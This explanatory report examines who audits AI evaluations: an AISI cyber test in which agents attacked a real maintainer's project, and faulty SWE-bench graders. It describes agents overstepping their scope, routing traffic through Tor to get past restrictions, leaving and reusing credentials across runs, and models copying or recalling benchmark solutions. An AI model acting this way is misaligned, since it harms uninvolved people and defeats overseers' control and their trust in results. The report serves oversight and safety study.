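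AISI emphasises that no model escaped its sandbox. The sandbox separated the models from AISI's other systems but was not meant to keep them off the public internet, so it did not help the maintainer.

### An unstated rule

OpenAI gives the fullest description of the prompt. The prompt listed the networks to attack and several out-of-scope systems. AISI intended the models to act only against systems inside the simulated range, though they could fetch tools from the internet. The prompt did not explain how the models could and could not use the internet.

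AISI had allowed internet access without saying what it was for, and a list of forbidden systems can suggest that the rest are allowed, although a careful reader might infer that anything not listed as a target was off limits. AISI says it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training, which teaches them to behave as their developers intend, needed such instructions. In effect, AISI relied on the developers' training to make up for the rule it had left out.

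AISI set the task, configured the network and watched the machines, so responsibility was not split between organisations and AISI could have fixed the problem without asking anyone. A connection test before the runs would not have helped, because it would only have confirmed that internet access worked as planned. An auditor would have had to ask AISI for its intended boundary in writing, then look for that boundary in the prompt and the network's rules, neither of which included it.

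An auditor might also have noticed that the decision to allow open access was out of date. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not reassess it quickly enough as models improved. It already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* asks why AISI was running such a test without better controls four days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic had stopped its own cyber evaluations on 23 July, but AISI's runs, which included an Anthropic model, began two days later. It is unclear whether Anthropic had warned AISI by then.

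In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the task appear impossible to solve within the intended scope. AISI suspects that models use more transgressive methods when a task is nearly impossible. This can't be the full explanation, because some models that had the necessary instructions behaved the same way. But because of the mistake, the faulty runs were poor measurements of ability as well as a danger to outsiders.

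Stating the rule would probably have prevented much, but not all, of the behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran experiments at AISI after the incident and report them in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took the transcript at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code and condensed it into the kind of summary that a model uses to continue a long task. They then added evidence that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, and let the model carry on with simulated tools.

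After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even after 16 edits. The researchers then added an explicit instruction not to attack to the summary, and it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. The prohibition worked far better than evidence about the target, though the sample is small, and a rule in the original prompt might work better than one inserted halfway through. Other models behaved similarly. Six of the seven that the researchers tested often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said that real people would be harmed.

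### One developer's leftovers in another developer's run

Because the pipeline was shared, one developer's model could use what another developer's model had left behind. One agent posted public messages on GitHub, a platform for software projects, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts and materials, which later agents found and used. iTnews reports that a Mythos 5 agent deliberately published its account credentials for this purpose.

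In one of its two unsanctioned actions, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token (a credential that lets software use an account) while looking for a way into the range. Another developer's agent had left the token in public. OpenAI does not name the developer, but the agent was almost certainly Mythos 5, since AISI attributes all the other unsanctioned actions to that model.

Leftovers like these make the results less reliable as well as weakening containment. An evaluator that runs a model 43 times wants 43 independent attempts, but if later runs pick up accounts and advice from earlier ones, a success may be partly due to a previous run. When two developers' models use the same ranges, that previous run may have been by a competitor's model. Blame is also harder to assign. OpenAI's model used the token, but the token was there only because of the earlier run.

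OpenAI could not have checked for this beforehand without seeing a competitor's transcripts. Anthropic could in principle have discovered that its model had published credentials, but it might not have known whose model would run next. Only AISI had both sets of records and the timetable, so the evaluator should be accountable for anything a model leaves behind.

The check needs to cover more than the evaluator's own machines, because replacing a virtual machine deletes the files stored on it but not a message on GitHub. The evaluator has to list every account, credential and file that a model created outside the test environment, then revoke or remove them before the next run. It may need help, as AISI did when it worked with GitHub to clean up. AISI was also testing some agents in parallel, so a check between runs would have come too late for them. Preventing models from creating outside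 accounts or posting in public would be more reliable.

An auditor could test whether a shared pipeline keeps customers' runs separate by leaving a harmless marker during one customer's run and checking whether the next customer's model can find it. This would give each developer some evidence without showing it anyone else's transcripts. OpenAI has included how credentials are handled in its review of outside testing, so it could require such evidence before supplying a model.

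### Detection and notice

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code the agent had submitted. Within about an hour of the alert, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the relevant machines. It also disabled internal access to its most capable models.

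The response to the alert was fast, but the unsanctioned behaviour had begun as early as 25 July. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch this evaluation as it ran. Its general security monitoring detected the traffic because the agent had used Tor to get round restrictions on GitHub. An agent that did similar things over an ordinary connection might not have triggered the alert. AISI then reviewed all 122 runs for similar behaviour, using automated scanning and expert reading.

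Reading a few transcripts during the test could have exposed the problem sooner. If a reviewer picks 12 of the 122 at random, the chance that none of the ten bad runs is among them is

(110/122) × (109/121) × … × (101/113) ≈ 0.34,

so the reviewer has about a two in three chance of opening at least one. This assumes that all the runs have finished, and a reviewer working on the second day would have had fewer to choose from. Still, the task is far easier than finding six bad runs among the 141,006 that Anthropic searched in July.

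AISI told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after the alert and one day before both organisations published their accounts. AISI had already stopped every run in the evaluation, whichever developer's model it involved, so the delay was less dangerous than a similar one might have been at a private evaluator with several separate projects. But OpenAI could have used those days to look for the same behaviour in tests elsewhere. OpenAI's review of outside testing is also meant to produce clearer rules for notifying developers of incidents and escalating them.

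AISI also told GitHub before publishing, and contacted other affected parties. Obsolete criticizes the test but praises AISI for releasing a thorough 35-page technical report within a week of discovering the problem.

### What AISI changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes before resuming them. Staff would have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. AISI would introduce monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions during a run. It would also redesign evaluations on the assumption that a capable model may try to exceed its remit, and add checks that each task is correctly specified and solvable by the intended route.

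On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made the three changes and could resume most of its evaluations. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on computer security, had supported the work. AISI described this as a first phase.

The security expert Bruce Schneier considered AISI's lessons good, according to Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The lessons address the faults AISI found. A network rule works whether or not the model accepts an instruction, and live monitoring reduces reliance on a lucky alert. Tighter internet controls should make it harder for models to leave things for one another, although the three promises do not specifically mention this.

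AISI has also been searching its old tests, and had scanned around 40,000 past transcripts by the time of iTnews' report. AISI calls this auditing, and it is valuable, but AISI is checking its own work.

### Anthropic's objection

Anthropic responded on 4 August that the test had removed the models' normal safeguards, according to Shivam's *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test*. Anthropic repeated the point in its own analysis of the incident on 23 October. It also said in that analysis that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

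AISI agrees that these conditions do not reflect how developers make their models available, and says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Nine bad runs out of 43 is therefore not an estimate of how often Mythos 5 would behave this way for a customer.

The objection does not excuse the test, because safeguards on a commercial product do not protect people whom a model approaches during an evaluation without them. If anything, removing the safeguards makes containment more important. The missing filters also do not explain the difference between models. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that when Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models under similar conditions. Anthropic accepts that the behaviour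 is important to study.

If Anthropic's internal systems would have flagged the behaviour at once, as the company claims, a version that raises an alarm without blocking anything could have run during AISI's test. It would not have affected the measurement of the model's abilities and might have saved up to three days. AISI and Anthropic would have had to agree on who received the alarms, since a government evaluator may not want a developer to watch its tests. They would also have had to allow for missed detections, like the one in Anthropic's own tests of its monitors on the earlier Mythos 5 incident.

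### Who audits a government evaluator

AISI's incident report does not mention any standing body that inspects its test environments, only a single outside review. In August AISI said it intended to bring in METR, the evaluator that Anthropic had also asked to investigate its incidents, and that the two were still working out the scope. By the time Järviniemi and colleagues wrote, AISI was sharing transcripts and access with METR. Anthropic had meanwhile done its own analysis, under terms that let a few researchers at both organisations read the unredacted transcripts and a larger group read redacted ones.

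METR's review can count as an audit because METR did not run the test. But AISI chose the reviewer, negotiates the scope and could have decided against a review, which also comes only after the event. Anthropic's analysis is less independent, since Anthropic made the model and has an interest in how much of the blame falls on the test. The NCSC is separate from AISI but helped with the new controls, so if it inspected them it would partly be checking its own work.

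Ministers and Parliament can make AISI answer for its conduct, but that is different from inspecting its network. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told The Indian Express that the models' actions had failed and that "AISI caught it and stopped it quickly". His account is true of the hour after the alert, but it leaves out the days before and the missing monitoring. Members of Parliament can press for a fuller account. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that when Anthropic did not give AISI early access to a later model, Mythos 5.1, AISI's director explained the position in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons business committee. But a committee without technical staff at the test site depends heavily on what AISI tells it.

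That committee has since called for a statutory AI regulator separate from AISI, with powers that include pausing high-risk testing. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* lists the weaknesses the committee identified, which mostly concern developers, and describes AISI as a source of technical evidence for ministers. The proposed regulator could fill the gap only if the legislation applied to government evaluators as well as companies.

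The government's plans are similarly incomplete. In October, Narayan announced amendments to a cyber security bill so that serious AI incidents "can be properly reviewed", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Such a review begins after something has gone wrong. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a Cabinet committee to oversee the government's work on AI, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. He also wanted independent experts to check that developers were managing their risks, but LBC mentions no equivalent check on AISI.

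Developers could also audit AISI's environment. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains that AISI has no legal power to compel developers to share models and relies on their goodwill. A developer can therefore put pressure on AISI by refusing to supply a model until it has seen proof that the environment is safe, which is reasonable after July. But AISI exists partly to find faults in those developers' models, and a company that expected an embarrassing result could cite security as a reason to withhold its model. It would be safer for an outside auditor, with no model under test and no part in building the controls, to inspect the environment and give every developer the same findings.

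## SWE-bench: a shared benchmark audited by one of its users

AISI could fix the faults in its July test on its own. It is much less clear who is responsible for fixing faults in SWE-bench, the programming benchmark that competing developers share. The largest published checks of the benchmark came from OpenAI, which itself competes for high scores on it.

Wrong scores can affect safety decisions. In 2024 OpenAI was using SWE-bench to help judge how well its models could act on their own. That ability is one of the risks covered by its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A grader that rejects correct solutions makes a model look less capable than it is.

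### How a software fix becomes a test

Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and five other researchers released the original SWE-bench in 2023. They built it from GitHub, where users of a software project post "issues" (bug reports and requests for changes) and programmers submit fixes, usually with tests to show that they work. Each SWE-bench problem comes from an issue that one of 12 Python projects had already resolved.

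The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code as it stood before the fix, and has to change the code. The grader runs two sets of tests that the model was not given. One set fails on the old code and passes with the human programmer's fix. The other passes both before and after that fix and checks that nothing else has broken. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

This makes grading easy and automatic. But the programmers wrote many of these tests to check a particular fix, knowing how it worked, so a different fix may solve the problem and still fail the tests.

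OpenAI knew of this weakness early on. Its *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company and the benchmark's authors tried to remove the bad problems. They had 93 software developers label 1,699 problems, with three developers on each, and discarded any problem in which even one of the three saw a serious fault. This removed 68.3% of the problems, and OpenAI chose the 500 in SWE-bench Verified from the remaining 540 or so.

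The data company Scale AI released a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, in September 2025. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) present it in *SWE-Bench Pro* as closer to the work of professional programmers. It has 1,865 problems: 731 are public, 276 come from the private code of 18 startups, and Scale holds back the other 858. According to Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *SWE-Bench Pro*, experts rewrote vague issues instead of discarding them, added a list of requirements, and checked the tests for relevance and random failures. Where necessary, they told the model what interface the tests required.

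### A correct solution marked wrong

One faulty problem in Verified comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Pylint includes a program called pyreverse, which draws diagrams of how code is organised. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, a programmer's notes on what kind of value a variable should hold. If a type hint marked `a` as a string, the user wanted the diagram to show that.

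The programmer who fixed this wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, and there are many ways to read type hints without it. But the test file begins by importing `get_annotation`. If a model gives its function another name, or puts the same logic inside an existing function, the import fails, none of the tests in that file run, and the grader records a failure without checking any diagrams.

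OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls such tests "narrow". It also describes "wide" tests, which check for things the model was never asked to do. In one problem from SymPy, a mathematics package, the original fix resolved three issues. The benchmark gives the model only one of them, but its tests cover all three.

Both problems had got past three reviewers in 2024. Faults like these are probably easier to spot when a reviewer can look at a rejected solution and ask what is wrong with it. If so, some of the audit has to wait until models have attempted the problems.

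### The February audit

OpenAI published its audit of SWE-bench Verified on 23 February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark explained the slow progress. It ran its o3 model on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 problems, 27.6% of the set, that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

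The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). About 49 had narrow tests, 26 had wide tests and seven had other defects.

The 59.4% fault rate applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, although The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reported it as the rate for the whole benchmark. OpenAI selected problems that a model often failed, and one reason for failing is a grader that rejects correct solutions, so such faults should be much more common among the 138 than among the other 362. If the other 362 had no faults, the overall rate would be 82 out of 500, or 16.4%, which is the lowest rate the audit supports.

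The 138 problems selected were also unlikely to include many with the opposite fault, a grader that accepts wrong solutions, because models tend to pass those problems. To estimate how common lenient graders are, OpenAI would have had to review problems that o3 solved easily.

Even the minimum of 16.4% is well above an earlier outside estimate. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) checked 40 of 85 problems that none of five leading entries had solved, and judged 14 invalid. At that rate, about 30 of the 85 would be invalid, or 6% of the benchmark. Allowing for problems that only one or two entries had solved raised the estimate to 10%. They concluded that the error rate was relatively low, between 5% and 10%.

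The difference may be because OpenAI had more reviewers for each problem and studied a wider group of problems, including ones that o3 sometimes solved. The two teams may also have disagreed about what a programmer can reasonably infer from the surrounding code. But anyone who relied on the 2025 review would have trusted the benchmark too much.

### Problems the models had already seen

In its February audit, OpenAI also looked for contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes the problems or their solutions. It had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for 15 turns on each problem. GPT-5 could see the official fix and the tests. A second model rated how much each answer revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the solution away.

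Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of one issue and its fix from only the problem's identifier. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a comment from another project's original code. GPT-5.2 recalled the exact change that solved a third problem. These answers are hard to explain unless the models had seen the material in training. But OpenAI published examples without saying how often this happened, so nobody else can tell how many points contamination adds to a score.

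GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, which involves Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't clearly specify. The model's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. That doesn't prove the model had seen the benchmark, because a programmer could have found the same information in Django's release notes. But it illustrates how contamination can help a model pass narrow tests that an equally good programmer would fail, since the original fix contains the arbitrary details those tests require.

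Later scores suggest that this happens often. A perfect programmer without inside knowledge who failed all 82 faulty problems would score 83.6%. Morph, a company that sells AI coding tools, lists a self-reported score of 95% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. To reach 95%, a model must solve at least 57 of the 82. Either the model memorized or guessed the hidden requirements, or OpenAI's reviewers wrongly called some of the problems impossible.

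OpenAI stopped publishing scores on Verified, asked other developers to do the same, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It had checked Pro for contamination and found fewer and milder cases, but did not report checking Pro's graders.

### The July audit of SWE-bench Pro

Five months later, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of Pro's 731 public problems. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and earlier attempts by models, and flagged 286 problems as suspicious. AI agents that could run the code then investigated each flagged problem several times before a researcher made the final decision, and this review found 200 broken problems. In a separate review, five software engineers examined each flagged problem and found 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the 731 problems were broken.

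The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one broken problem from the Open Library project. The instructions called for one space in a piece of text, but the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

The three reviews differ in what they examined:

| Review | Benchmark | Reviewed closely | Judged faulty | Faulty problems as a share of the benchmark |
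|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain, June 2025 | Verified, 500 problems | 40 of the 85 that five leading entries all failed | 14 | 5–10%, by extrapolation |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Verified, 500 problems | 138 that o3 often failed | 82 | At least 16.4% |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Pro, 731 public problems | 286 flagged by a filter | 200 or 249 | 27.4% or 34.1% |

The July estimate has a better basis than the February one because the filter covered every public problem. But the other 445 received no close review, so the count excludes any faults the filter missed. The engineers may also have been inclined to find fault, since they saw only problems the filter had flagged. OpenAI did ask them to form their own opinion before reading the filter's analysis, which should have helped.

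Mixing some unflagged problems into the engineers' work would have addressed both weaknesses. If 5% of the unflagged problems were broken, a random sample of 60 would have about a 5% chance (0.95^60) of including none of them. Finding no broken problems in the sample would therefore have been fairly good evidence that the filter had missed no more than about 20.

The audit also doesn't directly cover the 1,134 problems that Scale keeps private or holds back, which make up 61% of Pro. Scale built them in much the same way, so similar faults are likely, but only Scale can check for them.

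The best models must have passed at least 105 of the 249 problems that the engineers rejected as broken. A model that failed all 249 could score at most 66%, but the best models had reached 80.3%. Some of the rejected problems had tests that accepted incomplete fixes, which the engineers chose as the main fault in about 69 problems, or 9.4% of the benchmark. Models may have passed others by recalling or copying the official fix. In June the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped Pro from its index of coding agents because some models had copied solutions from a project's stored history.

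### An auditor with a stake in the result

OpenAI stood to gain from Pro's removal. On Artificial Analysis' index, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, had scored only 31 points on Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests. When Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with another benchmark, Codex's overall score rose from 65 to 76, and it overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73. The Decoder had raised a similar possibility about Verified in February, noting that a contaminated benchmark can inflate the scores of a company's rivals.

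This does not make OpenAI's findings wrong. Anyone can look up the Pylint problem and see that the test depends on a name that doesn't appear in the issue, and Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro for a different reason. But the totals are harder to check because, as Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each problem in either audit. It had released the annotations behind Verified in 2024. Publishing the verdicts would let a competitor with the opposite interest challenge them.

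OpenAI was a reasonable choice to audit Verified because it had helped make the benchmark and understood the graders, but it was only a user of Pro. Nobody had the job of rechecking either benchmark after release, and OpenAI's audit of Verified came 18 months after its launch. The audits took a lot of work, with at least 828 individual reviews in February and 1,430 in July, and every developer could use the findings without sharing that work, as in the volunteer's dilemma.

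Developers kept publishing scores they had reason to doubt. Ganhotra notes that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April, it marked its Pro score with an asterisk about evidence of memorisation, and that Anthropic added a similar footnote for Claude Opus 4.7. A developer that publishes a score is responsible for that claim even if it did not help write the benchmark.

Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include the results of any manual review, the hidden requirements in the tests, the checks for leaked solutions, and a second score on any cleaner subset. He would apply the same rule to the private benchmarks that developers now cite, which outsiders cannot check. The rule would make a missing audit obvious to readers, but someone would still have to pay for the audit, and a leaderboard's owner could comply by disclosing that there had been none.

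### How the benchmarks' makers responded

Scale released a second version of Pro's public set on 22 September, about two months after OpenAI's audit. According to Morph, it has 642 validated problems, 89 fewer than before. It also keeps models offline while they work and grades their solutions in a fresh environment. Morph does not describe the new version as a response to OpenAI, and in late October Scale's leaderboard page still did not mention the audit or the new version.

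If the 642 problems come from the original 731, removals can account for at most 89 of the 249 that OpenAI's engineers rejected. Scale must have repaired the other 160 or more, disagreed about them, or left them broken. Scale reports that the official fixes pass on all 642, which confirms that the tests run but is little evidence that they are fair. The official Pylint fix passes its tests too, because the tests were written for it. A better check would confirm that the grader accepts several different correct solutions to each problem.

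Scale had made smaller repairs before the audit. In February it removed some outdated tests, including ones that passed only in 2025, according to the news list in Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* repository. The original SWE-bench authors have also fixed many problems with running their benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on how Epoch runs the test. Epoch now labels Verified "Flawed", although the page repeats the earlier estimate of a 5–10% error rate.

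Academic review does not replace an audit of the benchmark. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, lists *SWE-Bench Pro* among its 2026 posters, but conference reviewers judge the paper and can't be expected to test hundreds of graders.

### Owners who corrected their own work

Epoch owns another benchmark, FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. On 12 June 2026 it published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest group, Tier 4, shrank from 50 problems to 43. In March, METR fixed a fault in the statistical model behind its estimates of "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI model completes half the time. The fix lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

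Clear ownership did not prevent the mistakes. Epoch's 42% is higher than OpenAI's estimate for Pro, though the figures aren't directly comparable, since an error in a problem doesn't necessarily make every score on it wrong. Epoch's correction also came 11 months after Tier 4 launched. But clear ownership made the mistakes easier to correct, because Epoch and METR could replace their own problems and figures, and readers knew whose correction to use. OpenAI could tell people to stop using Pro, but it could not repair the official version or withdraw another developer's score.

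Both corrections came from owners checking their own work, so neither was an audit. But METR lowered its own striking figures, which is some reason to trust its correction.

### Shared harness software

Open-source harnesses divide responsibility differently. AISI develops its harness, Inspect, in public on GitHub, where users can report faults and propose changes. As the maintainer, AISI decides which changes enter the official version, so it is the right organization to contact about a bug in Inspect's code. It does not control which version users install or how they configure the machines on which the model acts.

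Epoch's records for SWE-bench Verified illustrate how much is left to the user. Epoch runs the benchmark with Inspect's tools, but it writes its own prompt, sets its own limits, blocks network access and deletes the parts of each project's history that contain the human fix. It also found and fixed a bug in how it counted the text that Google's models produced while reasoning. When Epoch installed a newer version of Inspect in February 2026, it recorded that it did not expect the change to affect scores. Rerunning a few models on both versions would have tested that expectation.

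Epoch also excludes 16 of the 500 problems because they do not run reliably on its machines. For one model, GPT-5 Mini, it calculates that this changes the score from 59.9% to 59.8%. But OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 problems and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, so scores published under the same benchmark name came from different sets of problems.

Users find faults in shared software because they run it at scale. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, ran SWE-Bench Pro with an open-source framework called Harbor. Its paper *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* says that the first large runs exposed several faults in Harbor, and that CAIS contributed the fixes. CAIS also checked its set-up by reproducing the score OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. This check can catch mistakes in CAIS's own configuration, but not a fault that affected OpenAI's run in the same way.

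According to Morph, a user of Scale's grading software reported in July that it stopped waiting for some test suites after 60 seconds and counted the solutions as failures without displaying an error. A user who looked only at the final score would have blamed the model.

Fixing the code does not correct scores that people have already published. Morph says that the maintainers of mini-swe-agent, the harness behind the top entries on Scale's leaderboard, closed a report in March about models finding the official solutions. Scale has not said whether those entries used the repaired version, and the maintainers can't tell because they don't have the records of Scale's runs. Whoever publishes a score has to record the version that produced it, watch for later bug reports, and rerun the test when a fault could have changed the result.

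## Conditions and contracts between developers and evaluators

Developers usually have no contract with the maintainers of a free harness, but an evaluator needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, so the developer can attach conditions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August after the Irregular and AISI incidents, lists practices that the company has asked all outside testers of its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to. Anthropic had paused these tests and resumed them with the practices in place, and it says it follows the same practices itself.

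### What Anthropic asks of evaluators

Anthropic had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The new practices add several more, but Anthropic says much less about who should verify them.

| Practice | Purpose | Who acts | Who verifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No internet access by default | To protect outsiders even if the model ignores its instructions | The evaluator | Nobody named; Anthropic helps decide on exceptions |
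| Configuration checked before every evaluation | To catch settings that are wrong or have changed | Not stated, but presumably the evaluator | Nobody named |
| Environment probed under supervision | To find weaknesses before the real runs | The evaluator, using the model under test | The people supervising the probe |
| Tasks confirmed solvable | To remove one reason for a model to look outside the scope | The evaluator | Nobody named |
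| Scope written as instructions | To tell the model what it may do, whatever it believes about its surroundings | Whoever writes the prompt | Nobody named |
| Live monitoring | To end a run that leaves its scope | The evaluator | A person whom the monitor alerts |

The ban on internet access has one standing exception, the evaluator's connection to the model. The evaluator keeps the access keys for that connection outside the test environment. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope. This is the only point in the list where Anthropic promises to take part in a decision about the environment.

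One evaluation can consist of thousands of runs with different settings, so a single configuration check at the start may not be enough.

For the supervised probe, the evaluator tells the model to look for weaknesses in the configuration, try to escape, and stop and report if it succeeds. The environment has no internet access during the probe and ideally sits inside a second sandbox, so that the model stays contained even if it escapes the first. The probe could reveal escape routes that a simple connection test misses. A clean result shows only that this model did not find and report a way out in the time it had.

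Anthropic wants boundaries phrased as instructions because claims about the environment can turn out to be false. The statement "You do not have internet access" was untrue at Irregular, and Anthropic thinks the contradiction may have led Claude to question whether the systems it saw were real. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies even if an engineer has left a connection open. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November, warns against relying on prompts alone, and Anthropic's list does not rely on them alone.

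Live monitoring may be the hardest practice to carry out. The monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and is given the scope of the exercise. But according to Irregular, existing tools flag most of the attacks that a model is supposed to make. Suppose an evaluator performs 5,000 runs, one run in 10,000 would leave its scope, and the monitor wrongly stops 1% of the others. It would stop about 50 legitimate runs, with only 0.5 genuine incidents expected.

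Protecting outsiders is worth losing fifty runs, but the losses could distort the score. If the monitor tends to stop the boldest attempts, the model will look less capable than it is. The evaluator should publish the number of stopped runs beside the result. Ending the run automatically is still better than waiting for a person to judge each alarm. In its reviews of training environments, Anthropic found that people had sometimes dismissed flags as false positives and left flawed environments in use.

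### What Anthropic had been checking

Anthropic's security work before the incidents included using its models to look for weaknesses in its own sandboxes and monitoring its internal coding agents. Anthropic admits that "What this work missed was evaluations—and third-party evaluations above all." It watched some high-risk evaluations live, but generally it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. The break-ins at Irregular were so rare that a small sample would probably have contained none.

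When Anthropic searched transcripts from its recent internal evaluations, it found various sandbox misconfigurations there too. Models had used them, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere. An evaluator could reasonably ask Anthropic for the same evidence that it has to give Anthropic.

Anthropic was stricter about its own training environments. In April it froze changes to them for about a month, flagged more than 10% for problems such as broken tasks and misconfigurations, and required every repaired environment to pass a new certification before reuse. Evaluators have only had to commit to the practices, and Anthropic has not described a comparable certification for their environments.

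Anthropic could check some of the practices itself. Every request to the model passes through its systems, so it could read the prompt to confirm that the scope is there and look for signs that the model is receiving data from the public internet. It has already built a classifier for its own evaluations that detects unexpected internet access and blocks the model's next action. But it cannot see an evaluator's firewall rules or where the evaluator stores its keys, so to check those it needs evidence from the evaluator or permission to inspect the machines.

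### What the other developers have said

On 4 August OpenAI promised to review its approach to outside testing "in the coming weeks". The review was to cover many of the same topics as Anthropic's list, plus how OpenAI handles requests to lower a model's safeguards and how evaluators report and escalate incidents. Anthropic's list does not include reporting to the developer or to other customers. OpenAI also planned to bring together national AI institutes, evaluators and rival developers. OpenAI does not appear to have published the results.

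OpenAI's other publications are not a substitute. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives advice on designing tests that validly assess a model, and came out on 29 May, two months before the first disclosure about Irregular. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI began to require stronger isolation for its own research computers. It reviewed each type of work before allowing it to resume, and reports "great cost and delays" to its research. These rules would be a useful starting point for conditions on evaluators, but they apply to OpenAI's own systems.

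In September OpenAI also published four areas and seven principles for outside safety assessors (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle is that the developer should have time to fix what an assessor finds before the assessor publishes it. The document appears to cover what assessors should test and how they should report, and to have little bearing on how an evaluator should contain a model.

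Google and Meta have said less. Google said it worked with Irregular to change the testing process, and Meta promised a retrospective. An evaluator or another customer cannot learn from either statement what these developers now require.

### Three contract terms

A testing contract usually covers one engagement, but a fault may lie in equipment that many engagements share. The October commentary in SC Media proposes three contract terms to address this.

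The first is a dated record of each run. It would include the version of the harness or environment, the actual network access, the targets, the model and its safeguard settings, whether the customer shared machines with others, and where the evidence is stored. A contract may already promise that the environment is isolated, but that promise doesn't help if it turns out to be false. The evaluator should therefore measure what the machines can reach and record the result, because copying the intended settings would repeat any mistaken belief about them.

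The proposed term would also require the evaluator to notify every customer whose runs used a materially faulty configuration, harness or shared service, regardless of who found the fault. The notice would identify the runs and their dates, the control that failed, any activity on outside networks, and any evidence the evaluator had not yet examined. An ordinary notice clause covers only the customer's own engagement, for example if the evaluator exposes the customer's data or credentials.

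When Martin asked in August whether the fault had affected other customers, Irregular would not go into details. Component-based notice would have given every affected developer a contractual right to an answer, though it would not have entitled a journalist to one. Irregular argued that its customers' cases were "not materially separate incidents". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident." Component-based notice would have made the number of incidents less important, because the evaluator would have had to notify every customer that had used the faulty component even if it regarded the whole affair as one incident.

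Finally, a contract could give a customer the right to have the evaluator check the customer's past runs for a known fault and report the result. Without this right, logs may have expired by the time anyone needs them, or engineers may have changed a setting without recording which runs used it. SC Media expects that the right would push evaluators to keep good records from the start. It would help smaller customers most, since leading developers can often get an answer through their existing relationship with the evaluator.

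### A fault found during another customer's test

Suppose an evaluator sends the traffic from its test networks through a gateway that should block all outside connections. On 3 March an engineer installs version 14 of the gateway's settings, which lets some connections through by mistake. Nobody notices until 10 June, during a test for developer B. The evaluator looks up version 14 in its run records:

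| Developer | Runs since January | Runs using version 14 | What the evaluator owes the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000, all in January | 0 | A written answer, if A asks |
| B | 2,000, all in June | 2,000 | Notice covering all 2,000 |
| C | 3,000, from late February to mid-March | 1,200 | Notice listing the 1,200 |
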